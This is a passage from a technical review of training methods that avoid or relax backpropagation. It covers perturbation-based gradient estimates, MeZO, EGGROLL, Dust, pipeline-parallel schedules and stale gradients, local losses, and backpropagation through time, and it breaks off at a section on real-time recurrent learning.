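In the two-weight network, the gradient is (−2, −0.5) and the loss is 0.5. Suppose v is (1, −1) and ε is 0.01. The weights become 0.51 and 1.99, and the loss falls to 0.4852, which gives a rate of about −1.48, close to the exact rate of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. Using the exact rate, the estimate is −1.5 × (1, −1) = (−1.5, 1.5). A descent step with this estimate correctly raises the first weight but lowers the second, which the true gradient would raise.

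If v is (1, 1) instead, the rate is −2.5 and the estimate is (−2.5, −2.5). The average of the two estimates is (−2, −0.5), exactly the gradient. The estimate is also correct on average when the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A single estimate can be wrong about many weights, but it never points against the true gradient overall, because the dot product of the two is (g·v)², which can't be negative.

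Forward-mode differentiation finds g·v exactly, without subtracting two losses. For every number in the forward pass, the program also computes that number's rate of change along v. In the example with v = (1, −1), the hidden activation changes at a rate of 1, so the output changes at a rate of 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. Multiplying by the output error of −1 gives g·v = −1.5. The program can discard each rate as soon as the next layer has used it. Baydin and colleagues, who revived this method in 2022, called the resulting estimate a forward gradient.

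### The noise grows with the network

A correct average is of little use if the individual estimates are wild. Suppose the entries of v come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Such noise looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate the axes until the gradient lies along the first one. The estimate is then |g|v₁v, and its squared length is

|ĝ|² = |g|² (v₁⁴ + v₁²v₂² + … + v₁²vₙ²)

The first term in the brackets averages 3 and each of the other n − 1 terms averages 1, so

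average of |ĝ|² = (n + 2)|g|²

With a million weights, the gradient estimate is typically about a thousand times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is noise. The learning rate therefore has to be smaller, which slows training roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

Averaging several estimates improves accuracy slowly. For a network with n weights, the squared cosine between the average of N independent estimates and the true gradient is about N/(N + n + 1). A network with a million weights therefore needs about a million estimates to get within 45 degrees of the gradient. Finite differences would give the exact gradient in the same number of passes. Random noise saves work only if training can succeed with estimates much further than 45 degrees from the gradient.

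Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* that the number of perturbations has to grow with the number of weights to keep the relative noise constant. Each forward pass also takes more computation in a larger model, so the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size.

*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) shows that training can stall with too few perturbations. A language model with 355 million weights, trained from scratch using one random direction per step, stalled at a loss near 8.5, while AdamW with backpropagation got below 3.0. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2's usual vocabulary gives a loss of about 10.8. With one direction, the average cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00004 for this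 model, whatever the shape of the loss.

### Perturbing activations instead of weights

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only a thousand outputs. The smaller number can be enough because the gradient for the layer's weights is δxᵀ, and the layer already knows its input x. Only the thousand numbers in the error δ are missing, so the program can add noise u to the outputs and estimate

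gradient for W ≈ (δ·u) u xᵀ

where δ·u is again the measured change in the loss. For a single example, the average squared length of this estimate is 1,002 times that of the true gradient, compared with 1,000,002 times for noise on the weights. Researchers call the method node perturbation or activity perturbation.

Adding noise to the activations rather than the weights also makes better use of a batch. The noise averages out faster if every example gets its own, but with noisy weights this would require a different weight matrix for every example, which is slow on chips. Noise on the activations takes only one more addition per output, so all the examples can still share one large matrix product. The drawback is that the program has to store the layer's input x until it knows how the loss changed.

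Singhal and colleagues found that, on a six-layer network learning CIFAR-10, the cosine with the true gradient averaged 0.0003 for noise on the weights and 0.016 for noise on the activations. They then improved the guesses using information from the forward pass. For example, a rectified unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero, so there is no point in perturbing it. They also multiplied the guess by the transposed weights of the next layer, since the real error passes through those weights too. This raised the cosine to 0.030, but using the transposed weights brings back weight transport.

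Even with these better guesses, one step lowered the loss by only about 0.2% as much as a step with backpropagation. Singhal and colleagues say their methods aren't ready for practical use and are slower than backpropagation with checkpointing. *An Educated Guess* (2026) continues this line of work by deriving its search directions from statistics of the forward pass.

### Adding local losses

Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, reduced the noise in the gradient estimate in a different way. When a single loss depends on the perturbations in every layer, the effect of any one layer is hard to separate from the rest. They gave the network many losses instead, each depending on only a few perturbed units. To do this, they divided the network by depth into blocks, by position into image patches, and by channel into groups that didn't mix. One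 of the larger networks had about a quarter of a million losses.

The table gives test error in percent. "Local losses" means that no gradient passed between blocks, and ordinary gradients still trained the last layer.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backprop | 2.4 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Backprop, local losses | 2.8 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Feedback alignment | 2.9 | 39.9 | 94.6 |
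| Noise on weights, one loss | 8.6 | 56.0 | 97.7 |
| Noise on activations, one loss | 3.8 | 59.7 | 98.8 |
| Noise on activations, local losses | 2.6 | 30.7 | 58.4 |

With a single loss, networks trained with either kind of noise learned little on ImageNet, and noise on the activations did slightly worse than noise on the weights despite its theoretical advantage. With local losses, noise on the activations came within four points of backpropagation trained on the same losses. The remaining 18 points of the gap to ordinary backpropagation came from the local losses, which have the familiar weakness of training layers without regard to the layers above.

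The noisy method's win on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the noise probably helped by limiting overfitting. Backpropagation fitted the training images perfectly but misclassified a third of the test images, while the noisy method still had a training error of 19%.

### Fine-tuning with MeZO

MeZO, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies weight perturbation to language models that are already trained. It measures the loss once with random noise added to the weights and once with the same noise subtracted, then moves all the weights along the direction of the noise. It stores the random number generator's seed rather than the noise itself, and regenerates the noise when needed.

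Training with forward passes only is attractive because it saves memory. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) estimates that training a model with 30 billion weights takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with Adam and about 60 with forward passes only, which is no more than it takes to run the model.

According to the (n + 2) formula, this should have been impractical. Malladi and colleagues argued that the speed of convergence depends on how many directions the loss curves in, rather than the number of weights. A noisy step along a flat direction does no harm. If fine-tuning a pretrained model involves only a few hundred curved directions, the noise slows training about as much as it would in a network with a few hundred weights. The run that stalled at 8.5 suggests that a model starting from random weights does not have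 this advantage.

MeZO is still slow, with runs of 100,000 steps. Chaubard and colleagues did better with less computation by taking far fewer steps and averaging many more perturbations in each. They also added one pass without noise, which lets the method give less weight to directions in which the loss has high curvature.

### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies apply the same estimate to a population. Each member is a copy of the network with its own noise, and the update is the average of the noise, weighted by how well each member did. The members can run on separate machines that exchange only their scores. But if each member has its own noise on every weight, it needs its own copy of every weight matrix, and a chip that loads new matrices for each member spends most of its time moving data.

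EGGROLL, from Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, builds the noise for each matrix from two short lists of random numbers, a and b. The noise on the weight from input i to output j is aⱼbᵢ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, that takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. If the layer's input is x, its output is

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σ(b·x)a

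where σ sets the size of the noise. Every member shares the weights in the first product, which takes a million multiplications per input. The second term adds about 2,000. For models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times as fast as with ordinary noise, and up to 91% as fast as simply running the model.

Although each member's noise is this simple, an average over thousands of members can change the matrix in any direction. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that the simplification adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise in a layer 4,096 units wide, assuming that the loss is locally close to linear. EGGROLL makes each perturbation take much less compute, but a model with more weights still needs more perturbations.

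Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch using populations of up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies of the model. All its weights were eight-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity came from clipping numbers too large for eight bits. Backpropagation needs an approximation such as the straight-through estimator to get a useful gradient through such operations, whereas a perturbation method only needs to run them.

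The model reached 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. It did much worse with a population of two, which is roughly what MeZO uses. Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline for a transformer, and 3.40 is a high loss. The recurrent networks in the synthetic-gradient experiments of 2016 reached about 1.34 bits per character, though on simpler text.

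The results for fine-tuning are more convincing. With the same hardware and training time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle using EGGROLL and 23% using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation. EGGROLL also raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. In these tasks, the model receives a reward only after it finishes its answer, so backpropagation also relies on a noisy estimate of the gradient and loses much of its advantage.

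Chaubard and colleagues returned to pretraining and, like Ren and colleagues, split up the loss. They divided the training text into clusters and trained a separate small network on each. With two networks totaling 8.4 million weights, the loss after 150 GPU-hours was 1.76 nats per byte (2.5 bits). A single network trained with weight noise reached 2.00 to 2.11 nats, and EGGROLL reached 2.21. With separate networks, the noise in one doesn't interfere with training the others, but the networks can't learn shared features.

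### Dust

Dust, which Q Labs released in October 2026, is the most serious attempt so far to pretrain transformers without a backward pass. It combines the large populations of evolution strategies with noise on the activations. For token t, the program changes the output y of a linear layer to

yₜ + σaₜ

where aₜ is fresh Gaussian noise for every token. Each token behaves as if it had passed through a slightly different network, although there is only one set of weights. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population. A forward pass over 2,048 tokens tries 2,048 different perturbations of the layer, whereas EGGROLL has to give each member a sequence of its own.

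The program then has to work out how much credit to give the noise at each token. In a language model, each token can influence the predictions that follow it, so noise at one token may change the loss at many later ones. 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes how Dust calculates this credit. The reward for the noise at a token is the improvement in that token's loss plus the improvements at later tokens, which count for less the further away they are. If the loss improves by 0.2 at the token and by 0.1 at the next one, and the weight halves with each later token, the reward is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

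The reward-weighted average of the noise estimates the error at the layer's output. Multiplying this estimate by the layer's input gives the weight gradient, as in backpropagation. Dust therefore replaces only the step in backpropagation that carries errors down from layer to layer. An ordinary optimizer then updates the weights.

When many layers are noisy at once, their effects on the loss get mixed up. Dust perturbs different types of layer separately and saves the undisturbed results, so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole network each time. The types also have different credit rules:

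- Most layers get their reward from the change in the token losses.
- The parts of an attention module (which decide what each token takes from earlier ones) get theirs from how the noise changes the module's output. The program compares that change with the error it has already estimated for the output.
- For the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, the program adds noise to saved scores and recomputes only the loss. This is cheap enough for a very large population.

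The rule for attention is effectively a short backward path. The program runs only forward passes, but the rule uses an error estimated at the module's output to assign credit to the parts inside the module.

Dahal and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 243 million weights on up to 20 million tokens of web text. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, Dust matched backpropagation at large populations and beat it in several settings. But some of those wins come from extrapolating fitted curves beyond the populations tested, as 机器之心 points out. Dust with 64 samples also did better than EGGROLL with 16,384 members. Dahal and colleagues estimate, again by extrapolation, that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL overall.

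The most surprising result is that the model with 243 million weights had a lower loss than the one with 2 million at most population sizes, and gained more from extra samples. Noise on activations depends on the width of the layers rather than the number of weights. If all the growth were in width, 120 times as many weights would mean only about 11 times as many outputs per layer. That explains why the larger model can learn at all, but not why it does better. Dahal and colleagues suggest that it offers a larger space to search, possibly with a better shape.

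With AdamW, Dust still performed worse than backpropagation. SOTAAZ Lab independently repeated the experiments and roughly reproduced the results for a single pass over the data with plain gradient descent, but found only a small difference between Dust and backpropagation. Backpropagation clearly outperformed Dust once it had a better optimizer or more passes over the same data.

Backpropagation also used far less computation. It takes the equivalent of three forward passes, so if each of Dust's 64 samples needed a full forward pass, Dust would take about 21 times as much arithmetic. Reusing saved results reduces the computation for some samples, while separate passes for different layers add to the total. Q Labs accepts that Dust must use several orders of magnitude less computation before it can be considered a replacement for backpropagation.

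### The Noise speedrun

After Dust, Q Labs started a public contest called Noise. Entrants train a model with 37.7 million weights on 10 million tokens of text, which they may go through at most once. The rules forbid automatic differentiation in forward or reverse mode, including forward gradients, and any backward pass written by hand. One track rewards the lowest final loss, and the other rewards the shortest time to a loss of 4.2.

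| | Dust baseline | After ten days | Backprop with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to loss 4.2 | 1.76 hours | 1.6 seconds | – |
| Lowest loss | 4.167 | 3.676 | 3.769 |

The time fell by a factor of about 4,000. The lowest loss was below that of backpropagation with Adam, but the entrants had also improved the optimizer, and backpropagation with that optimizer still reached a lower loss. These were the records in late October 2026, when Q Labs announced it would increase the training text to 30 million tokens.

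According to Q Labs, the large improvement behind both records came from replacing random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a set of mutually orthogonal patterns of +1 and −1. The two patterns in the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the smallest such set, and together they gave the exact gradient. Likewise, 512 Hadamard patterns can measure the slopes for 512 outputs exactly as long as the loss is close to linear, while 512 random patterns would give an estimate only within about 45 degrees of the true gradient. Another entrant measured credit once at the top of the network and passed it down to every block. Others divided the work among several GPUs and wrote faster code.

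Q Labs had argued that brute-force search would win as computing power grew. In the first ten days of the speedrun, however, entrants improved on random search by measuring systematically and by building in more knowledge of how credit moves through a transformer. This is good engineering, but it makes the winning methods look more like backpropagation, except that they measure slopes instead of calculating them.

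### Does it count as pretraining?

Malladi has objected that the losses in results of this kind are too high to count as pretraining, and that the number of training tokens is the wrong axis for comparing methods. If two methods reach the same loss after 10 million tokens, a graph of loss against tokens makes them look equal even if one ran the network hundreds of times on each token.

The speedrun partly answers the second objection, because one of its tracks measures time. A method that reaches the target in 1.6 seconds can't be using an enormous population. But Q Labs' announcement gives only losses for backpropagation, not times, and time depends on the number of GPUs and the quality of the code. A fair comparison would give both methods the same machines and equally careful tuning. Chaubard and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, which is closer to what Malladi asks for, though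 at 2.5 bits per byte their networks are also far from a useful language model.

The first objection largely holds. A loss of 3.676 corresponds to a perplexity of about 39. The Adam-trained models in Orvieto and Gower's experiments reached about 22, with roughly four times as many weights and 320 times as much text. This comparison is rough because the text and token sets differ. The contest's small dataset is partly responsible for the gap, since backpropagation with Adam only reaches a loss of 3.769 on 10 million tokens. With so little text, no method can show that it would keep improving at the lower losses where most of real pretraining takes place.

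The only evidence about longer training comes from Dahal and colleagues, who compared Dust's estimates with the true gradients at scales of up to a billion tokens and found that they stayed well aligned. That is encouraging, but a good estimate at one point in training doesn't show that training a model this way throughout would work. Q Labs also concedes that most of the records are refinements tuned to this one setting and that larger models will need more fundamental changes.

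### Local, but not layer-wise

Weight perturbation needs very little information at each weight. A weight's update depends on its own noise and on one number, the change in the loss, which the program can broadcast to the whole network. This makes it a local learning rule of the loosest grade, with no transposed weights and no errors passed from layer to layer. (The better guesses of Singhal and colleagues and Dust's rule for attention are less strict.)

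Training with forward passes only doesn't make the updates layer-wise, however. In MeZO, EGGROLL and Dust, every layer needs the loss of the whole network before it can update, so update locking remains, and the network usually has to run more than once before any layer changes. Only the blocks in Ren and colleagues' method could update earlier, because of their local losses rather than the noise.

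## What local updates would mean for parallel training

If a layer could update without waiting for the layers above it, its machine could stay busy. How much time this would save depends on how long machines still wait in large training runs. In the earlier example, four machines were each idle three-quarters of the time, but they handled only one batch at a time, which large runs avoid.

### How machines share the work

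Engineers divide training among machines in three main ways. In data parallelism, which one-bit gradients speed up, each machine has a copy of the network and processes a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so each graphics processor (GPU) multiplies by part of a weight matrix. The GPUs must exchange results within every layer, which requires very fast links.

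Pipeline parallelism splits the network by depth. Each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends its activations to the next stage. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) say in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* that the method works particularly well across the slower connections between servers.

Large runs combine these methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model trained on 2,048 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages. Within each stage, 64 GPUs shared the model's "experts", which are subnetworks that each process only some of the words. Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, also used 16 stages and split each layer eight ways.

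Local updates would mainly help with pipeline parallelism, where different machines hold different layers. Copies of a layer on different machines would still have to average their gradients, and the parts of a layer split across machines would still have to exchange results.

### The idle time in a pipeline

Pipelines reduce waiting by splitting each batch into micro-batches, so the first stage can start on the next micro-batch while the second stage works on the previous one.

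Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. The last stage receives its first micro-batch after p − 1 units and then works for m units, so the forward pass takes m + p − 1 units in total. Each stage is busy for only m of them. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so the idle fraction is

(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With four stages and one micro-batch, this gives the three-quarters from the earlier example. With eight stages and eight micro-batches, it is 7/15, or 47%. With 64 micro-batches it falls to 7/71, or about 10%.

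Decoupled updates could save this time. Eliminating it would make training 1.9 times as fast with eight micro-batches, but only 1.11 times as fast with 64. However, *Breaking the Bubble* (Elam, Mendelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of micro-batches is limited, because the total batch can't grow indefinitely and GPUs handle very small micro-batches inefficiently.

### Better schedules

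The backward pass computes an error and a weight gradient at each layer, but the layer below needs only the error. Qi and colleagues therefore sent errors down as early as possible and computed the weight gradients when a GPU would otherwise have been idle.

If the forward pass, the error and the weight gradient each take one unit of time per micro-batch, an ordinary schedule leaves each of the p GPUs idle for 3(p − 1) units per batch. A schedule by Qi and colleagues reduces this to p − 1 units without using more memory. Another eliminates the idle time but stores activations for up to 2p − 1 micro-batches instead of p.

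In a test on a model with 28.3 billion weights, using 32 GPUs and 96 micro-batches, the automatically chosen low-memory schedule was 14% faster than the ordinary one. The automatically chosen high-memory schedule was 30% faster but used 74 gigabytes per GPU instead of 43. With 256 micro-batches, its advantage shrank to 14%. The training losses were identical to the last bit because the schedules changed only the order of the work.

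*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calls the extra memory negligible in large clusters, though this test used 74 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU.

DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, also overlaps computation with communication, so a GPU can work on one micro-batch while sending data for another. It feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which requires two copies of the weights. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this two-way arrangement later turned out unnecessary.

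*One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much idle time lengthens training in a 16-stage pipeline, assuming communication adds no delay.

| Schedule | 16 micro-batches | 32 micro-batches | 64 micro-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 47% | 23% |
| Zero-bubble, low memory | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| DualPipe | 29% | 15% | 7% |

With 64 micro-batches, even a perfect decoupled method could be at most about 7% faster than DualPipe, or 11% if the GPUs recompute activations to save memory.

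### Gradients that arrive late

A pipeline can also avoid idle time by starting the next batch before the previous one has finished. The program applies each gradient when it arrives, but the gradient is stale because the weights have changed since the forward pass that produced it.

Stale gradients can prevent learning even on a simple problem. Suppose the loss is ½w², so the gradient is w, and the learning rate is 1. Starting from w = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum at 0 in one step. If every gradient arrives one step late, w goes through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats forever. With a learning rate of 0.25, w would converge to 0 despite the delay.

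*Decoupled Parallel Backpropagation with Convergence Guarantee* describes an early method that uses stale gradients. The forward pass runs through K modules in order, but then all the modules run their backward passes at once, using errors they received earlier. The last module's error is current, while the first module's is K − 1 steps old. If the forward pass takes time F and the backward pass takes time B, a training step takes

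F + B/K

For a 110-layer ResNet, the forward pass took 32% of the time. Splitting the other 68% across four GPUs should reduce a step to 0.32 + 0.68/4 = 0.49 of its original length, and the measured speed-up was only about two. By comparison, an ordinary four-stage pipeline with 16 micro-batches would in theory be 4 × 16/19 = 3.4 times as fast as one GPU, with exact gradients.

PipeDream, another early method, overlaps the forward passes too. Each stage updates after every backward pass, so with 16 stages the first one uses gradients that are 15 updates old. It also has to store old versions of its weights, so that each backward pass uses the same weights as its forward pass.

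Long delays can add more training time than they save. Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, divided the same language model into more and more stages and found that it converged up to 5.81 times more slowly. They attribute this to Adam scaling each weight's update separately. When the loss curves most sharply along directions that combine many weights, Adam's updates swing back and forth, so a late update may point the wrong way. On a model with three billion weights, applying Adam along those directions instead took 81.7% fewer training steps than the best earlier asynchronous method.

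A later version, PipeDream-2BW, updates the weights only once per full batch. Every gradient is therefore one step old, regardless of the number of stages, and each GPU needs only one extra copy of its weights. Zmushko and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on a language model with 360 million weights. The table shows the validation loss.

| Optimizer | No delay | One-step delay | One-step delay, corrected |
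|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| Lion | 2.624 | 2.654 | 2.642 |

The delay severely harmed AdamW but hardly affected Muon. More momentum also helped, probably because an average over more steps depends less on the newest gradient.

The correction resembles the error feedback used with one-bit gradients. Suppose the program lowered a weight by 5 at the last step, but the correct amount, according to the gradient that has just arrived, was 3. The program lowers the weight by 3 for the current step and adds back the excess 2, so the weight falls by 1.

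With Muon and this correction, a model with ten billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.906, the same as without delay. Zmushko and colleagues estimated the time saved from the schedule rather than measuring it.

Elam and colleagues did measure time. Their method, PACI, stores no old weights, so a stage may run a micro-batch's backward pass with newer weights than its forward pass. To limit this mismatch, each stage adds up gradients over several micro-batches before updating. In a pipeline with N stages that update after every a micro-batches, at most

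(N − 1)/a, rounded up

updates can happen between the two passes. With eight stages and updates after every four micro-batches, the limit is two.

PACI trained GPT-2 Medium on eight GPUs to about the same perplexity as an ordinary pipeline. It was up to 1.69 times as fast with batches of 128 sequences and 1.41 times as fast with batches of 256. The comparison didn't include a zero-bubble schedule, but Elam and colleagues estimate that PACI would run at about the same speed as the high-memory zero-bubble schedule, with the memory use of an ordinary pipeline.

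### Reversible layers

Stale gradients don't solve the memory problem, because early stages have to store activations for many batches until the errors arrive. *PETRA* (Rivaud, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this storage by using reversible layers, whose inputs can be recomputed from their outputs.

A reversible layer splits its input into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other. Suppose the halves are 3 and 2, and the function doubles the second half. The layer outputs 7 (3 + 2 × 2) and 2. To recover the original 3, the program computes 7 − 2 × 2. In PETRA, the weights may have changed by then. If the function now multiplies by 2.1, the program gets 7 − 4.2 = 2.8, which is close to 3 but not exact.

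These approximations reduced accuracy little, if at all. On ImageNet, an 18-layer reversible network reached 71.0% accuracy with PETRA and 70.8% with backpropagation. A 50-layer network reached 74.8% with PETRA and 75.4% with backpropagation. Rivaud and colleagues chose the number of batches between updates separately for each network. When the network updated after every batch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by one to three points.

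For the 50-layer network, PETRA used an estimated 20.3 gigabytes, compared with 44.5 for a delayed-gradient method that stores both inputs and old weights. But it has to send twice as much data forward and four times as much backward. It was 3.0 times as fast as basic model parallelism on ten GPUs and 2.4 times as fast on 18. The stages took turns in that baseline, so these figures don't show that PETRA is faster than a good pipeline.

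In all the delayed methods, gradients still travel back from the loss at the output through every layer above the one being updated, but they arrive late. A pipeline can therefore avoid most of the waiting without making its learning rule local.

### Layers that never wait for an error

A layer with its own loss can update while the next layer is working, but it still needs input from the layer below, so one slow layer can hold up all the layers above it.

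*Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs for Synchronous and Asynchronous Distributed Learning* (Belilovsky, Leconte and colleagues, 2021) adds a replay buffer between neighbouring layers. Each layer writes its activations and their labels to the buffer, replacing the oldest when it is full. The next layer reads recent examples, giving priority to those it has used least, and can reuse them if nothing new has arrived. This removes forward locking as well, so each layer can work at its own speed.

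One experiment simulated a slow machine by making one layer of a five-layer CIFAR-10 network update less often than the others. Accuracy held up until that layer was about 1.2 times slower, and it dropped only slightly when the layer was twice as slow, completing 25 epochs while the others completed 50. Even a very small buffer lowered accuracy only slightly.

In a direct test without the buffer, training a 110-layer ResNet with local losses was 5% faster than the 2018 delayed-gradient method on two GPUs and 18% faster on four. Since the delayed-gradient method was about 2.3 times as fast as backpropagation on four GPUs, local training was about 2.7 times as fast as backpropagation. An ordinary pipeline has a higher theoretical speedup of 3.4 times, though a real one would lose some time to communication.

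### Letting gradients cross a few blocks

Gomez, Key and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise between local and end-to-end training in *Interlocking Backpropagation*. Each block has a head with its own loss, and the gradient from that loss also passes through one or more of the blocks below. If each gradient reaches two blocks, the first block learns from the second block's head, the second from the third's, and so on. Information about the final loss can then reach the first block indirectly.

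The table shows percent accuracy for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, each divided into four blocks. It assumes that a forward or backward pass through one block takes one unit of time and that the network processes one batch at a time.

| Blocks each gradient reaches | Time per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (local) | 2 | 94.20 | 75.02 | 72.05 |
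| 2 | 4 | 95.05 | 78.09 | 74.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 95.42 | 77.84 | 76.27 |
| 4 (end-to-end) | 8 | 95.20 | 76.71 | 75.60 |

Three blocks were enough to beat end-to-end training on all three datasets, perhaps because the extra losses act as a regularizer. Overlap between blocks matters as well as how far gradients travel. In small convolutional networks, letting gradients cross between overlapping pairs of blocks worked better than purely local training with blocks twice as large.

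Local training did less well on language. For transformers trained for the same number of steps, end-to-end training had the lowest perplexity, and its advantage over local training grew with model size. After eight days of training, however, the local and two-block methods were ahead because they had completed many more steps.

The baseline in that comparison was slow because end-to-end training handled one batch at a time, which left its four accelerators mostly idle. When Gomez and colleagues let both methods use micro-batches, their timing model predicted that the two-block method would be 50% faster per batch with 15 or more accelerators. The end-to-end method in that model was GPipe, which has the same idle fraction as the simple pipeline, so the advantage over a zero-bubble schedule would be smaller. The two-block method also needs more computation, because most blocks run two backward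 passes instead of one.

### What decoupling costs

Belilovsky and colleagues found that heads can add little computation in image classification. They add more in language models, where a head has to score every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and layers 1,024 units wide, a single-matrix head has about 51 million weights, about as many as four typical transformer blocks. At a width of 8,192, the head is only about half the size of one block, so heads would add relatively little computation to large models with several blocks per stage.

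Lower layers keep changing during parallel training, so an upper layer spends part of its training adapting to features that later disappear. Belilovsky and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence has an extra term for this, which depends on how far the layer below is from its final state. Layers also change during end-to-end training, but the gradients for lower layers at least take the current upper layers into account.

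Some communication remains, because the activations still have to cross every boundary between machines. Local updates eliminate only the return traffic.

### Why large laboratories still train end to end

The published training recipes suggest that large laboratories would gain little from decoupling the layers' updates. In DeepSeek's setup, the main difficulty was communication between experts on different servers. That communication happens within layers, so training with local updates would still need much of it. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, overlaps this communication with computation and leaves little idle time if there are enough micro-batches.

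The loss in quality could be much larger than the gain in speed. Giving each layer its own classification loss raised the perplexity of Wu and colleagues' largest language model by half. Larger blocks would reduce the drop in quality, but a 7% gain in speed can make up for only a small drop. A laboratory that wants to eliminate the remaining idle time can instead use gradients that are one step late, which did not measurably raise the final loss of the ten-billion-weight model.

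### Slow links and small memories

The balance could change if the stages were far apart. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link transfers the 17 megabytes of activations for 2,048 words in about a third of a millisecond, while a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection takes 1.3 seconds. A GPU performing 100 trillion operations per second needs only about 0.12 seconds to train a stage with a billion weights on those words.

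On such a connection, sending the activations forward still takes about ten times as long as the computation, even without the return traffic. Belilovsky and colleagues reduced this traffic by replacing each small group of activations with the index of the closest pattern in a shared list. In one layer, four 32-bit numbers became a single 8-bit code, a 16-fold reduction before counting the data sent to keep the list up to date. Overall, traffic fell by a factor of 15 to 23. When the slow layer was one of the first two, accuracy usually fell by less than 1.5 points.

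A reduction of that size would bring the 1.3 seconds below 0.1 if the compression worked equally well for language models. End-to-end training could also compress its activations and errors, but during a long delay it would still have to wait or use stale gradients. A local stage with a replay buffer can keep learning from stored examples until the connection recovers.

Local training also helps when each machine has little memory. In an ordinary 16-stage pipeline, the first stage stores activations for up to 16 micro-batches, and it may need to store 31 if the schedule has no idle time. A stage with its own loss needs to store activations for only one, plus whatever is in its buffer. The advantage is less certain on a single machine, since backpropagation with small micro-batches used less memory than a Forward-Forward variant in Chen's tests. But when Belilovsky and colleagues split a ResNet-152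 into two locally trained halves, they could fit 38% more images on a 16-gigabyte GPU.

The evidence for training over slow links is still limited. Belilovsky and colleagues simulated the delays by randomly choosing which layer to update, and tested the buffer and compression only on small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

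## What local updates would mean for online training

Online training means learning from each example as it arrives and then discarding it. In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) study a strict form called streaming learning, in which the program stores no past examples and updates the network after every input. This would suit a robot that receives data continuously and has little memory.

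When the examples are independent, online training doesn't require a local rule. Backpropagation can process one picture, update every weight, and discard the picture and its activations before the next one arrives. Online training becomes difficult when a network's output depends on earlier inputs, because an error may then be due to a computation it performed many steps earlier.

### Backpropagation through time

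A recurrent network carries a memory, called its state, from each step to the next. The simplest has one unit:

hₜ = w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ

Here h is the state and x is the input. The weight u sets how strongly a new input affects the state, and w sets how much of the old state the network keeps. Suppose w is 0.5, u is 1, the state starts at 0, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The state over the three steps is then 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the target at the third step is 1, the error is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

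Backpropagation through time treats the three steps as three layers with the same weights and runs a backward pass from the last step to the first. The final state equals w²u, so its derivative is 2wu = 1 with respect to w and w² = 0.25 with respect to u. Multiplying these by the error gives gradients of −0.75 for w and −0.19 for u.

Backpropagation through time has to keep every input and state until the backward pass, so storage grows with the length of the sequence. A stream may never end, so training can't always wait for the end to update, and updating after every step would mean going back through the whole history each time.

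Truncation limits how far back the errors travel. With one-step truncation, the program treats the previous state, 0.5, as a constant. The gradient for w becomes −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375, half the correct value. The gradient for u becomes zero, because the current input is zero, so the network can't learn that it should have written the first input more strongly. (The helper models of the synthetic-gradient experiments can recover some of what truncation loses.)

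### Real-time recurrent learning

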